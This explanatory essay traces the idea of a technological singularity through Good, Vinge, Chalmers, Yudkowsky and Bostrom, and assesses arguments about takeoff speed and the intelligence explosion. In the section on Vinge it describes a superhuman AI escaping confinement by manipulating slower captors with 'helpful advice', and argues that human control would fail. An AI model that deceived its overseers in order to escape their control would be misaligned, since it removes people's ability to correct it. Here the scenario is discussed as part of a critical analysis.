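# The Technological Singularity: Hard Takeoff, the Singleton and the Limits of Forecasting

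## What is a technological singularity?

A technological singularity is a supposed future transition in which minds more intelligent than people begin to drive progress, after which change becomes very fast, hard to foresee, or both. In most versions these minds are computers, and people first build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. That work includes building AI, so the AGI helps build a better AI, which helps build a better one still, until the process produces superintelligence. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. The definition leaves open how anyone would build it and whether it would be conscious. Takeoff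 is the usual name for the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and estimates of its length range from hours to decades.

The word "singularity" is older than this story, and people have attached it to several others.

### Where the word comes from

Worry about runaway technology predates computers. According to the historical paper *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the American historian Henry Adams was theorising about ever-accelerating technological progress as early as 1904. The word "singularity" came in 1958, in the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's tribute to John von Neumann, a founder of computer science who had died the year before. In a passage reprinted in Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the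 history of the race", after which human affairs as people know them could not go on.

Ulam's recollection of von Neumann's remark is a single sentence that gives no argument and doesn't mention thinking machines. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) states that von Neumann used "singularity" to name an intelligence explosion, but this interprets Ulam's words in light of a later idea.

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine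 would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Nikola Danaylov points out in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (2012) that Good never used the word "singularity" himself.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the word "singularity" with the idea of superhuman intelligence. The earliest citation under *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction is a short piece he wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, though he later remembered using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel the year before. In *Omni* he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a turning point as hard to see into as the "knotted space-time" at the center of a black hole. He knew of Ulam's tribute to von Neumann but did not think it described quite the same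 thing. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the essay that made the term famous, he observed that von Neumann seemed to have been thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil then brought the term to a much larger public with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He defines the singularity as a period in which technological change becomes so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life, and he expects it around 2045. He also forecasts greater-than-human intelligence, but his definition does not mention it. Danaylov, who admires both men, concedes that Kurzweil's usage does not entirely match Vinge's.

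### Several ideas under one word

By 2007 the confusion was irritating people who took the subject seriously. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted the discussion into three schools, each with a core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to the future | The speed-up follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, and Alvin Toffler with a question mark |
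| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the result will be stranger than most science fiction | Knowing what a superhuman mind would do takes a mind at least as smart, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the ascent reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky himself |

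Yudkowsky's sorting is useful because it shows that the core claims support one another while the strong claims mostly do not. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the long-running trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction for 2099. If the event-horizon school is right, nobody can make that prediction, because it depends on what a smarter mind will do. If the intelligence-explosion school is right, the curve itself is wrong, because progress will no longer run at the speed of human engineers. A writer can hold all three core claims, but it is contradictory to combine the precise forecasts of the accelerating-change school with the unpredictability of the event-horizon school and the speed of the intelligence-explosion school.

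Some writers don't fit neatly into one row. Danaylov thinks Vinge belongs as much to the intelligence-explosion school as to the event-horizon school, and Sandberg remarks that even Vinge's 1993 essay uses "singularity" in several senses.

Sandberg lists nine definitions, some of which are Yudkowsky's schools under similar names. Among the others, a "phase transition" is a shift to a new form of organisation, comparable to single cells joining into bodies during evolution. In a "complexity disaster", society grows more interconnected, which increases both the rewards and the instability, until a crisis forces it to work differently. In "infinite progress", the rate of progress in some field goes to infinity in a finite time, though Sandberg notes that few people, if any, find this plausible.

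The oddest definition is the "inflexion point", in which technology follows an S-shaped curve and the singularity is the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down. This is close to the opposite of what most people mean by the term. Yudkowsky dismissed it as a definition with no argument and no consequences. That seems a little harsh, since Sandberg supplies a possible argument. If the universe holds only a finite number of useful facts, each discovery leaves the remaining ones harder to find, and knowledge levels off. One may doubt that the number is finite.

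Sandberg also treats scale and speed as separate from the definition of a singularity. Two people who agree on a definition can still picture very different events. A singularity might be local, with one AI or a small group advancing far ahead of the rest, or it might change the whole economy. It might unfold at the pace of computers or over historical time.

Later writers have tried to combine earlier definitions. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) concludes that all careful accounts of a singularity arriving by the middle of this century share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that a singularity is coming, defines the hypothesis slightly differently. In his version, it must name a quantity and claim that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, leading to a discontinuity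 in human history. Naming a quantity matters because "progress" has no units. Someone who expects progress to accelerate has not committed to much until they specify what will accelerate, such as chip speed, economic output or the score on some test.

### What a singularity is in mathematics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or not well behaved. In the singularities relevant here, a quantity goes to infinity at a finite date. The computer scientist Toby Walsh gives a simple example in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). In it, a quantity equals 1/(1−t), where t is time. The quantity starts at 1 and reaches 2 when t is 0.5, 4 when t is 0.75, and 8 when t is 0.875. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings occur before t = 1, where the formula is undefined. Exponential growth has no such singularity, because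 every doubling takes the same time and the quantity is finite at every date.

Walsh makes the comparison to criticize the name, correctly noting that many believers in a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth. A few writers do take the mathematics literally. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) distinguishes a weak singularity, where machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, where it approaches infinity in finite time. But even this paper acknowledges that physical limits would prevent any real machine from reaching infinite intelligence.

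An equation that gives infinity has usually left something out. Sandberg describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which more people produce more inventions, better technology feeds more people, and those people invent more in turn. In the model, world population reaches infinity at a finite date. Actual population growth departed from such a curve in the 1970s. The feedback was a sound description of earlier centuries, but it did not account for parents choosing to have fewer children. Any finite world will diverge from an equation of this kind before the date at which it gives infinity, and the equation cannot be used to predict whether a plateau, a collapse or slower growth will follow.

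Such models can still be useful. A model can be accurate for a long time before it fails, and a date at which it must fail is some evidence that a change of regime is coming. Sandberg complains that critics have dismissed the technological singularity as unphysical simply because of its name. Answering critics in 1998, Vinge said that he had never meant that anything becomes infinite. He liked the metaphor because it suggested "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and one needs a more complicated description.

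He took the word from mathematics by way of physics, where a singularity lies at the centre of a black hole. The Long Now Foundation's *The Singularity* quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who wrote that scientific laws would fail at such a point and that nobody could use them to foresee what came next. The event horizon is the boundary around the singularity, past which an outside observer can see nothing. Strictly speaking, the horizon is the better metaphor for the claim that "we cannot see beyond this date", and Yudkowsky named that school of thought after it.

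### Three claims that can come apart

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. Bostrom was one of the thirteen. His comment, *Singularity and Predictability*, divides the singularity into three claims, and the division is cleaner than most of what came later:

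- **Superintelligence**: people will create artificial intelligence that surpasses human intelligence.
- **Verticality**: there will come a time when technological development is extremely fast. The name refers to a graph of progress that rises almost straight up.
- **Unpredictability**: there is a point in time beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Bostrom also called this the "prediction horizon".

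Vinge seemed to believe all three, but none follows logically from the others, and it is not hard to imagine worlds in which only one is true.

Superintelligence could come without Verticality, a case Sandberg calls a "linear takeover". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that human intelligence stays at 100 on some scale while the best machine starts at 20 and gains 2 points a year. The machine matches humans in year 40 and reaches 300 a century later, without its progress ever speeding up. Onlookers might still be astonished around year 40, because people notice small differences in ability near their own level and hardly notice them far below it. The example is weak because it assumes that a machine at 300 contributes nothing to its own improvement. Anyone persuaded by Good's argument will reject that assumption, but the definition of superintelligence does not rule it out.

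Verticality without Superintelligence is easier to believe. Kremer's model curves sharply upward even though nobody in it is smarter than a human. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a version with machines, arguing that AI able to substitute for human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in a decade. The AI would only need to match the researchers it replaces, if there were enough of it and it worked quickly.

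Unpredictability could hold without superintelligence or accelerating progress. Weather forecasts are nearly useless more than a couple of weeks ahead, even though the atmosphere is neither intelligent nor speeding up. Human history might be similarly unpredictable over a century or two, even with steady growth and ordinary minds, if enough depended on accidents such as a war that nearly did not start. The reverse is also possible. In a passage that Roman Yampolskiy quotes in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Bostrom wrote that he was "not at all sure that Unpredictability would hold" even if the other two claims did. As an example, he predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

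Bostrom regarded it as a question about words whether there would have been a singularity if Superintelligence and Verticality came true but Unpredictability did not. In a 1997 mailing-list message, he preferred to reserve "singularity" for the burst of change, whether or not anyone can see past it, and to call the limit on prediction "the horizon". He feared that including ignorance in the definition would give people an excuse for not thinking.

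The claims are logically separate, but they can still be related. Vinge replied to Bostrom that Verticality was "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence, and someone who accepts this should treat evidence for superintelligence as evidence for Verticality too. But each such link needs its own argument, which may be wrong. Measurements of how fast AI research is moving are directly relevant to Verticality, but they are relevant to Unpredictability only if there is some further reason to think that fast change, or clever machines, must make every forecast fail.

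These three claims often appear with a fourth, that the first system or group to reach superintelligence could come to control the world. This would create a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In messages to a mailing list in 1998, Bostrom described a singleton as a power that faces no external competition and added that it could contain many independent minds, including human ones. Superintelligence and Verticality together do not guarantee a singleton, since several superintelligences of about equal strength might advance side by side, each too strong for the others to overrule. A singleton also does not require AI, since a human world government with no rivals would be one.

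## What did Vernor Vinge argue?

Vinge made his case most fully in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium that March. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "the human era will be ended" shortly afterwards. He asked whether people could prevent this and, if not, whether they could guide events well enough to survive. The paper is short, and much of its reasoning is by analogy.

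### From faster thought to the end of the human era

Vinge began with four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Developers might build computers that are "awake" and smarter than people.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

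Vinge took the number of routes as an extra reason for confidence. That reasoning holds only if the routes can fail independently, and he said the first three depend largely on better computer hardware. In *Technological Singularity*, a reprint with notes he added in 2003, Vinge (2013) conceded that the fourth also depends on it indirectly.

The computer route also depends on the assumption that a machine smarter than people will follow soon after one that equals them. Vinge saw "little doubt" of this but gave no argument for it. When the philosopher Max More questioned it in 1998, Vinge replied that most people he met found human-level machines harder to believe in than the step beyond them. Even if he was right about those people, their views are not a reason to expect smarter machines to follow soon.

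Vinge expected faster progress because of an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests changes on living animals, so that "the world acts as its own simulator". Animals can adapt and even invent, but often no faster than this process allows. People can test ideas in their heads, for example by imagining whether a branch will hold before climbing onto it. Vinge thought this let them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He argued that machines running such simulations much faster still would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from other animals.

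Vinge expected Good's intelligence explosion to follow at a quickening pace, with each generation of smarter minds arriving sooner than the last. He called this "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", though a process whose steps keep getting shorter may grow faster than exponentially. He thought developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come within the next century.

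The analogy gives some reason to expect a single jump in speed when thinking moves to a faster medium, but not a runaway acceleration. Hanson read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up with the processors that do the thinking. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much effect on economic growth. Vinge's defenders could answer that computers had so far done too little of the thinking to matter. Even so, the argument needs some account of how much extra progress a given increase in speed produces, and Vinge never supplied one.

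Vinge concluded that people would lose control. I. J. Good had written that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge thought Good had understood the runaway growth in machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's "tool" than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

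Vinge considered two ways to control a superhuman machine and rejected both. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had suggested the first, which was to confine such machines and examine their results before using them. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about half a minute of the captors' time, and sooner or later the prisoner would offer "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. The second way was to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge expected any rules strict enough to be safe to make the machine less capable, so competitors would prefer more dangerous machines. He used the same reasoning against a legal ban, which he thought would only ensure that somebody else built such a machine first. "But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote.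 His only support for this strong political claim is the size of the economic and military advantage at stake.

Vinge thought the human era could end in extinction, but he found some of the alternatives more frightening. In one, minds of roughly human ability would work as components inside larger machines, so devoted to a single task that a person who behaved the same way would be put in a mental hospital. In the best case he could imagine, humans would become their own successors and treat those who stayed behind kindly. In all of these futures, people as they are now no longer determine what happens.

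### The wall across the future

Vinge believed that science-fiction writers felt the effects first, because "hard" science-fiction writers have to tell specific stories about what technology may do. In his 1983 piece in *Omni*, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction excerpts under *Singularity*, he followed the comparison with a black hole with the claim that the world would "pass far beyond our understanding". He said this prospect already haunted some writers because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. In his view, a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

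Ten years later he described the same trouble as "an opaque wall across the future". He said writers had once been able to place their unimaginable beings millions of years away, but their most careful extrapolations now led to something unknowable in the near future. Even interplanetary empires seemed to belong to the time after humans.

Vinge's barrier is a limit on understanding, whereas a black hole lets no signal out. He explained in a 2001 interview that the creative impetus would no longer come from people, so the results would be "in some sense unknowable". This limit might well be partial, just as a dog may know when dinner is without following its owner's conversation.

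Vinge still made guesses about the world after the singularity. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", which is a human-like mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", which is a better kind of mind. To show the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living", run at high speed, would add up to a single human insight. He thought the best guesses would come from considering the strong kind. Strongly superhuman minds would exchange thoughts at widely varying speeds, some far beyond speech or writing. They could copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit a problem. He concluded that the new era would not fit the classical frame of good and evil, which assumes separate, unchanging minds joined by slow links. In 1998, his critics noticed the tension between these fairly detailed guesses and his claim that the era was unknowable.

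### How it might fail, and a gentler road

Vinge was more cautious about whether the singularity would come than his abstract suggests. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, but he also considered what signs might show that it was not coming at all. He cited a 1992 workshop on machine intelligence where most participants thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of the brain. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, and that the computers of the day might therefore be ten billion times too weak. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work. The world would have some very powerful gadgets but no runaway growth in intelligence, and progress would end in what looked like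 a golden age.

By 2003 Vinge thought the better objection to the Singularity was that engineers might have all the hardware they needed and never learn to organise it with software. He offered a half-joking law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the greatest possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. If hardware ten times as powerful added one point of effectiveness, hardware a million times as powerful would add only six, so exponential improvement in chips would yield slow, steady gains. Vinge did not claim that the law was true. When he first tried it out in 1998, he called it "a bungle" because he had no measure of effectiveness.

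Vinge said he would bet on the Counterpoint if people went on building large systems by conventional, deterministic software engineering, and on the singularity if they turned to non-deterministic methods borrowed from biology. The leading AI systems of 2026 are much closer to the second case, since they are neural networks that developers train instead of writing out rule by rule. This counts a little in his favour, though he described the test as more errant than his usual speculation.

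The 1993 paper also argues at length for what Vinge called intelligence amplification (IA), the use of computers to make people more capable instead of building separate minds. He thought this was very likely an easier route than AI alone, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. His proposals included tournament chess teams of humans and computers, and treating the internet as a combined human and machine tool. He also proposed direct links to the brain, which even at 100 bits per second would help stroke victims who otherwise had to communicate through menus.

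He had hoped to show that amplification was clearly safer, and he admitted that he had not. Amplification might create "a rather sinister elite", and humans carry millions of years of evolved rivalry that a machine designed from scratch might lack. He therefore preferred it only with reservations, and he did not want anyone to neglect AI research. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) gave a more practical reason for amplification, which was that researchers with amplified minds might keep up as the runaway approached. This might not slow anything down, but it could allow "some thoughtful consideration and control".

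### The restatement of 1998

In the discussion that Hanson organised, Vinge reduced his position to two claims:

1. The creation of superhuman intelligence is a plausible eventuality if technical progress continues for another few years.
2. Superhuman intelligence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than the advances of the past.

Vinge had earlier made a bolder claim, justifying the word "singularity" by saying that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". The journalist Kevin Kelly recorded the quotation, and Elon University preserves it.

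"Completely unknowable" is a much stronger claim than "less understandable." If the world after the singularity is completely unknowable, no forecast about it can be justified, so a single well-founded forecast would refute the claim. The claim that progress will be less understandable is compatible with any number of good forecasts, because it only compares future progress with past progress. Most people find quantum mechanics less understandable than billiard balls, yet physicists predict with it extremely well. The word "qualitatively" keeps some of the original claim's strength because it implies a difference in kind, but Vinge did not say which kind. The restatement also leaves out the runaway and the end of the human era. Vinge still thought both were likely, but a reader could accept the restatement's two claims and doubt either outcome.

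Hanson found the new wording hard to object to and turned to timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that descendants with a billion years to improve their technology might create superhuman minds and a world that is very hard to picture. Vinge, however, expected superhuman minds within decades and the transformation within a few years after that. Hanson wanted an analysis to support those dates but did not get one. He eventually gave up and concluded that Vinge's "singularity" meant little more than that big changes will follow the arrival of superhuman minds.

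Vinge said that his intuition still supported the bolder claim, though he had no "killer argument" for it, and he called the milder claim "still very credible". He had also begun to take a calmer picture seriously, in which a superhuman mind, like a human one, might do much of its work unconsciously. Its self-aware part might be no deeper than a person's, with an extraordinarily good intuition beneath it, and people could imagine such a creature reasonably well. The milder claim seems to be the part of his view that he was ready to defend in public, and it is a mistake to cite it as support for the rest.

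### Hard takeoff, soft takeoff or none

In a message to the mailing list headed *Singularity*, Vinge sorted the future into three cases for planning purposes: no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. In his 2003 notes, the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours in a hard takeoff and decades, perhaps more than a century, in a soft one. This leaves out a wide range of takeoffs between those lengths. Other writers usually call a takeoff hard if it lasts up to some months, too short for the rest of the world to respond, and soft if it lasts years or decades.

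Vinge also ranked the outcomes by likelihood, though he called it "really foolish" to bet. He put a very hard takeoff first, arising from huge numbers of small networked processors. He put no singularity at all second, because people never learn to manage complex software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's idea of humanity and its machines as one organism, which Vinge expected to bring a gentle takeoff. His two likeliest outcomes are nearly opposites, which is a reason to doubt that he predicted certain and sudden change.

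The distinction between soft and hard takeoffs mattered to Vinge because people can plan for a soft takeoff and experiment along the way. A hard one would resemble an avalanche. The worst case he could imagine was the climax of an arms race between two states, with decades' worth of spying squeezed into the last few hours and human judgment lost. He hoped for a soft takeoff but leaned towards expecting a hard one, mainly by analogy with early humans, who must have seemed impossibly quick to the animals around them. Later writers have argued about takeoff speed in much more detail.

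Oddly, his first category covers both the case where no singularity happens and the case where one happens but "is not recognizable". Vinge recalled that someone in the audience at a 1982 conference thought the Metaman version had happened centuries ago. An event that people could live through without noticing hardly fits the description of the singularity as an opaque wall.

### Why not call it a horizon?

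Other participants in 1998 preferred the word "horizon", because a horizon depends on where the observer stands and recedes as the observer approaches. In a second message headed *Singularity*, Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would see the change as a horizon, but he kept the word "singularity" for two reasons. First, human minds had been flexible enough to cope with earlier technological horizons, but this change would probably be as great as the difference between a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, and a human. Second, "horizon" suggests that the same traveller arrives on the other side, which Vinge doubted. He compared the change to a fertilised egg growing into a child, which the word "enhanced" hardly describes.

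If people grow smarter along with their machines, the future may be impossible for people today to foresee but quite clear to those who reach it. The roboticist Hans Moravec made this point to Vinge in 1982. He accepted Vinge's whole argument except for the name "singularity", because he intended to "ride that curve" and expected to follow what was going on.

Vinge never settled whether people can foresee what follows the singularity. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) returned to his strongest language, saying that events after the singularity would be as unimaginable to people "as opera is to a flatworm". In an interview a year later, reprinted in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he still leaned more than most toward the view that nobody can see past the event, but he allowed that this might be "a moot point" if people became smarter on the way there.

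## Why might human-level AI lead to superintelligence?

I. J. Good got from an ultraintelligent machine to an intelligence explosion in a few sentences. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (Chalmers, 2010), the philosopher David Chalmers took the same reasoning apart, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his name for superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is:

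1. People will build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.

Chalmers concludes that AI++, his term for superintelligence, will come. He allows centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each later step, and every step is conditional on there being no "defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision to stop.

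The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and complained on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. The paper does define them, but its comparison with a mouse provides no way to measure how far a system has progressed, which is a problem for the third premise.

### Getting past the human level

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain seems to be a machine, so people could eventually simulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too. Asking what human-level AI would lead to means assuming that it has been built, whether or not these arguments are sound.

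His case for the second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. If the method is "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems, AI+ should follow soon. Human reproduction already produces human-level intelligence, but people can't easily improve it to have more intelligent children. Brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a brain, has a similar drawback, because making an emulation more accurate only makes it a closer copy of the original brain. Machine learning looks extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. The leading AI systems of 2026 are products of machine learning, so the case for the second premise is strongest if human-level AI is developed from them.

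Human intelligence is unlikely to be the limit of what is possible, or of what humans can build. The human brain evolved to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, whereas a data centre can be far larger and use far more power.

Max More raised a better objection in the 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas. People already have human-level intelligence, but cognitive scientists have not used it to raise anyone above that level. He saw no reason why machines of the same ability should do better. He thought running them faster would not change much, because a community of humans can already divide the work.

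### Speed, copies and shared learning

The usual answer to More is that digital minds have advantages, such as speed, that do not depend on better ideas about intelligence. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and the researchers run on the computers. The first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years, as in Walsh's formula. Chalmers, who credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985, calls this a "speed explosion" and notes that it could happen without any gain in intelligence. Even without physical limits, the argument assumes that chip factories speed up along with the chip designers. Yudkowsky gave a short version of it in 1996 and later stopped endorsing the reasoning from hardware trends.

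Digital minds are also easy to copy. A human expert takes decades to raise and educate, whereas developers can run as many copies of a trained system as they have computers for. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers, 2012), Chalmers relied on speed and numbers to answer the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who had doubted that AI++ was possible. Chalmers asked him to imagine a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He argued that even if no better algorithms for thinking exist, such a being would be at least as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs.

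Copies can also share what they learn. Each one starts with everything the original had learned, and developers can train the next version on the experience of all of them. Research becomes less productive partly because people struggle to master an ever larger stock of knowledge, and David Thorstad, a sceptic about the singularity, concedes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that artificial agents excel at mastering it.

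More conceded that millions of very fast human-level minds, working together on science and technology, would improve things impressively quickly, though without a radical break. Because AIs are easy to copy, millions may well be the normal case. Still, they would reach AI++ in Chalmers's full sense only if they put some of their work into designing better minds, and if those minds could design still better ones.

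### The proportionality thesis

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If this is true, any system significantly more intelligent than its creator can design a successor that improves on it by at least as much, and enough generations of this lead to AI++.

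If each generation of AI is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains keep halving, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above the starting point.

These calculations require a scale on which "10 percent more intelligent" is meaningful. Chalmers admits that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic version of the first. He restricts it to scales that agree well enough with people's intuitive sense of intelligence, but that intuition provides little guidance.

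McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions already set a minimum size for each step, so the increases cannot shrink toward zero. He was right about the logic, but somebody still has to show that each system can be followed by one that is better by the required amount. Chalmers knew this, and thought that the prospects for a singularity might depend largely on the proportionality thesis. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had focused on it.

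His own evidence for the thesis is thin. He suggested that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing produced a computer and the average person nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, and that nobody denies that returns can be high for a while. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. The next step of the argument requires that Turing's machines could themselves design things, which is far from obvious. These objections seem right.

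Chalmers recounts a parody of Good's argument that he heard from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. A superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers suggested two possible reasons this conclusion fails. A teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and the capacity of the human brain limits what any teacher can achieve. AI designers might avoid the second problem because they can replace the brain. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone cannot make Good's conclusion believable.

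### Returns on thinking about thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated this as a question about investment. He asked about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking a system gets back when it spends its thinking on getting bigger, faster or better-designed minds.

Yudkowsky illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Whether the reaction grew depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. Below 1 the reaction dies away, and above 1 it grows. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the further decay of fragments. With the same k and no late neutrons, the output would have doubled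 every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky used the comparison to set out three possible cases for AI, not as an argument.

In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Returns grow only with the logarithm of the effort, as in Vinge's Counterpoint to Moore's law, so even a huge investment of thinking yields a small improvement, and reinvesting that improvement yields almost nothing more. In "intelligence combustion", k is just above 1. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades as clever people reinvested their discoveries, and AI joins that economy and gradually speeds it up. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

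Yudkowsky favoured an "intelligence explosion", with k well above 1 and short delays. He argued partly from evolution, which did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He inferred that better brains had not become drastically harder to find. He also argued that no human discovery, from farming to computers, had let people enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve its own mind directly. The second argument is stronger, because the first concerns how hard the problem was for natural selection, and engineers may find different parts of it hard. Yudkowsky called his summary of the fossil record "incredibly oversimplified" and left the size of the returns as an open problem.

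Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) puts the same issue into a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

The rate at which a system improves equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of improvement. If AI researchers double the effort while recalcitrance quadruples, progress slows to half its former speed. The formula is true almost by definition, so any forecast made with it depends on one's estimates of the two quantities.

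Bostrom expected recalcitrance to stay low at the critical stage. Thorstad finds three of his reasons plausible but modest. People could soon improve the first brain emulation, give a system more to read, or run it on better hardware, but none of this obviously leads to superintelligence. Developers have since tried something like Bostrom's example of reading the entire Library of Congress. They trained models on far more text than any person could read, and reading alone did not make the models superintelligent. Bostrom also suggested that one clever software insight might be enough, or that a system might start to improve quickly once its general reasoning became good enough to work on itself. Thorstad objects that these two suggestions only restate the hope they are meant to support.

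Bostrom and Thorstad also disagree about how much effort past progress in computing took. Bostrom supposed that the capacity of computers had been doubling every eighteen months under roughly constant effort. If so, recalcitrance was falling, because the same effort was producing ever larger gains. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant. Keeping up Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteenfold increase in research.

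This correction weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad thinks. The eighteenfold rise is in the research effort needed for each doubling, while Bostrom's formula uses the effort needed for each added unit. Leading chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, so each added transistor took far less research than before. Thorstad's stronger objection is that a computer with 33 million times as many transistors is not 33 million times as intelligent.

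### Do good ideas run out?

In 1998, Hanson questioned why each round of self-improvement should be no harder than the last. Some people, he said, picture an engineer who repeatedly works to become 1 percent smarter and finishes sooner each time because the last round helped. But sensible engineers make the easiest improvements first. Schools likewise teach the most valuable concepts first, and further schooling eventually adds less. IQ scores rose steadily through the twentieth century but did not accelerate. Computers made chip engineers much more capable for decades, but Moore's law did not speed up, because the design tasks also got harder.

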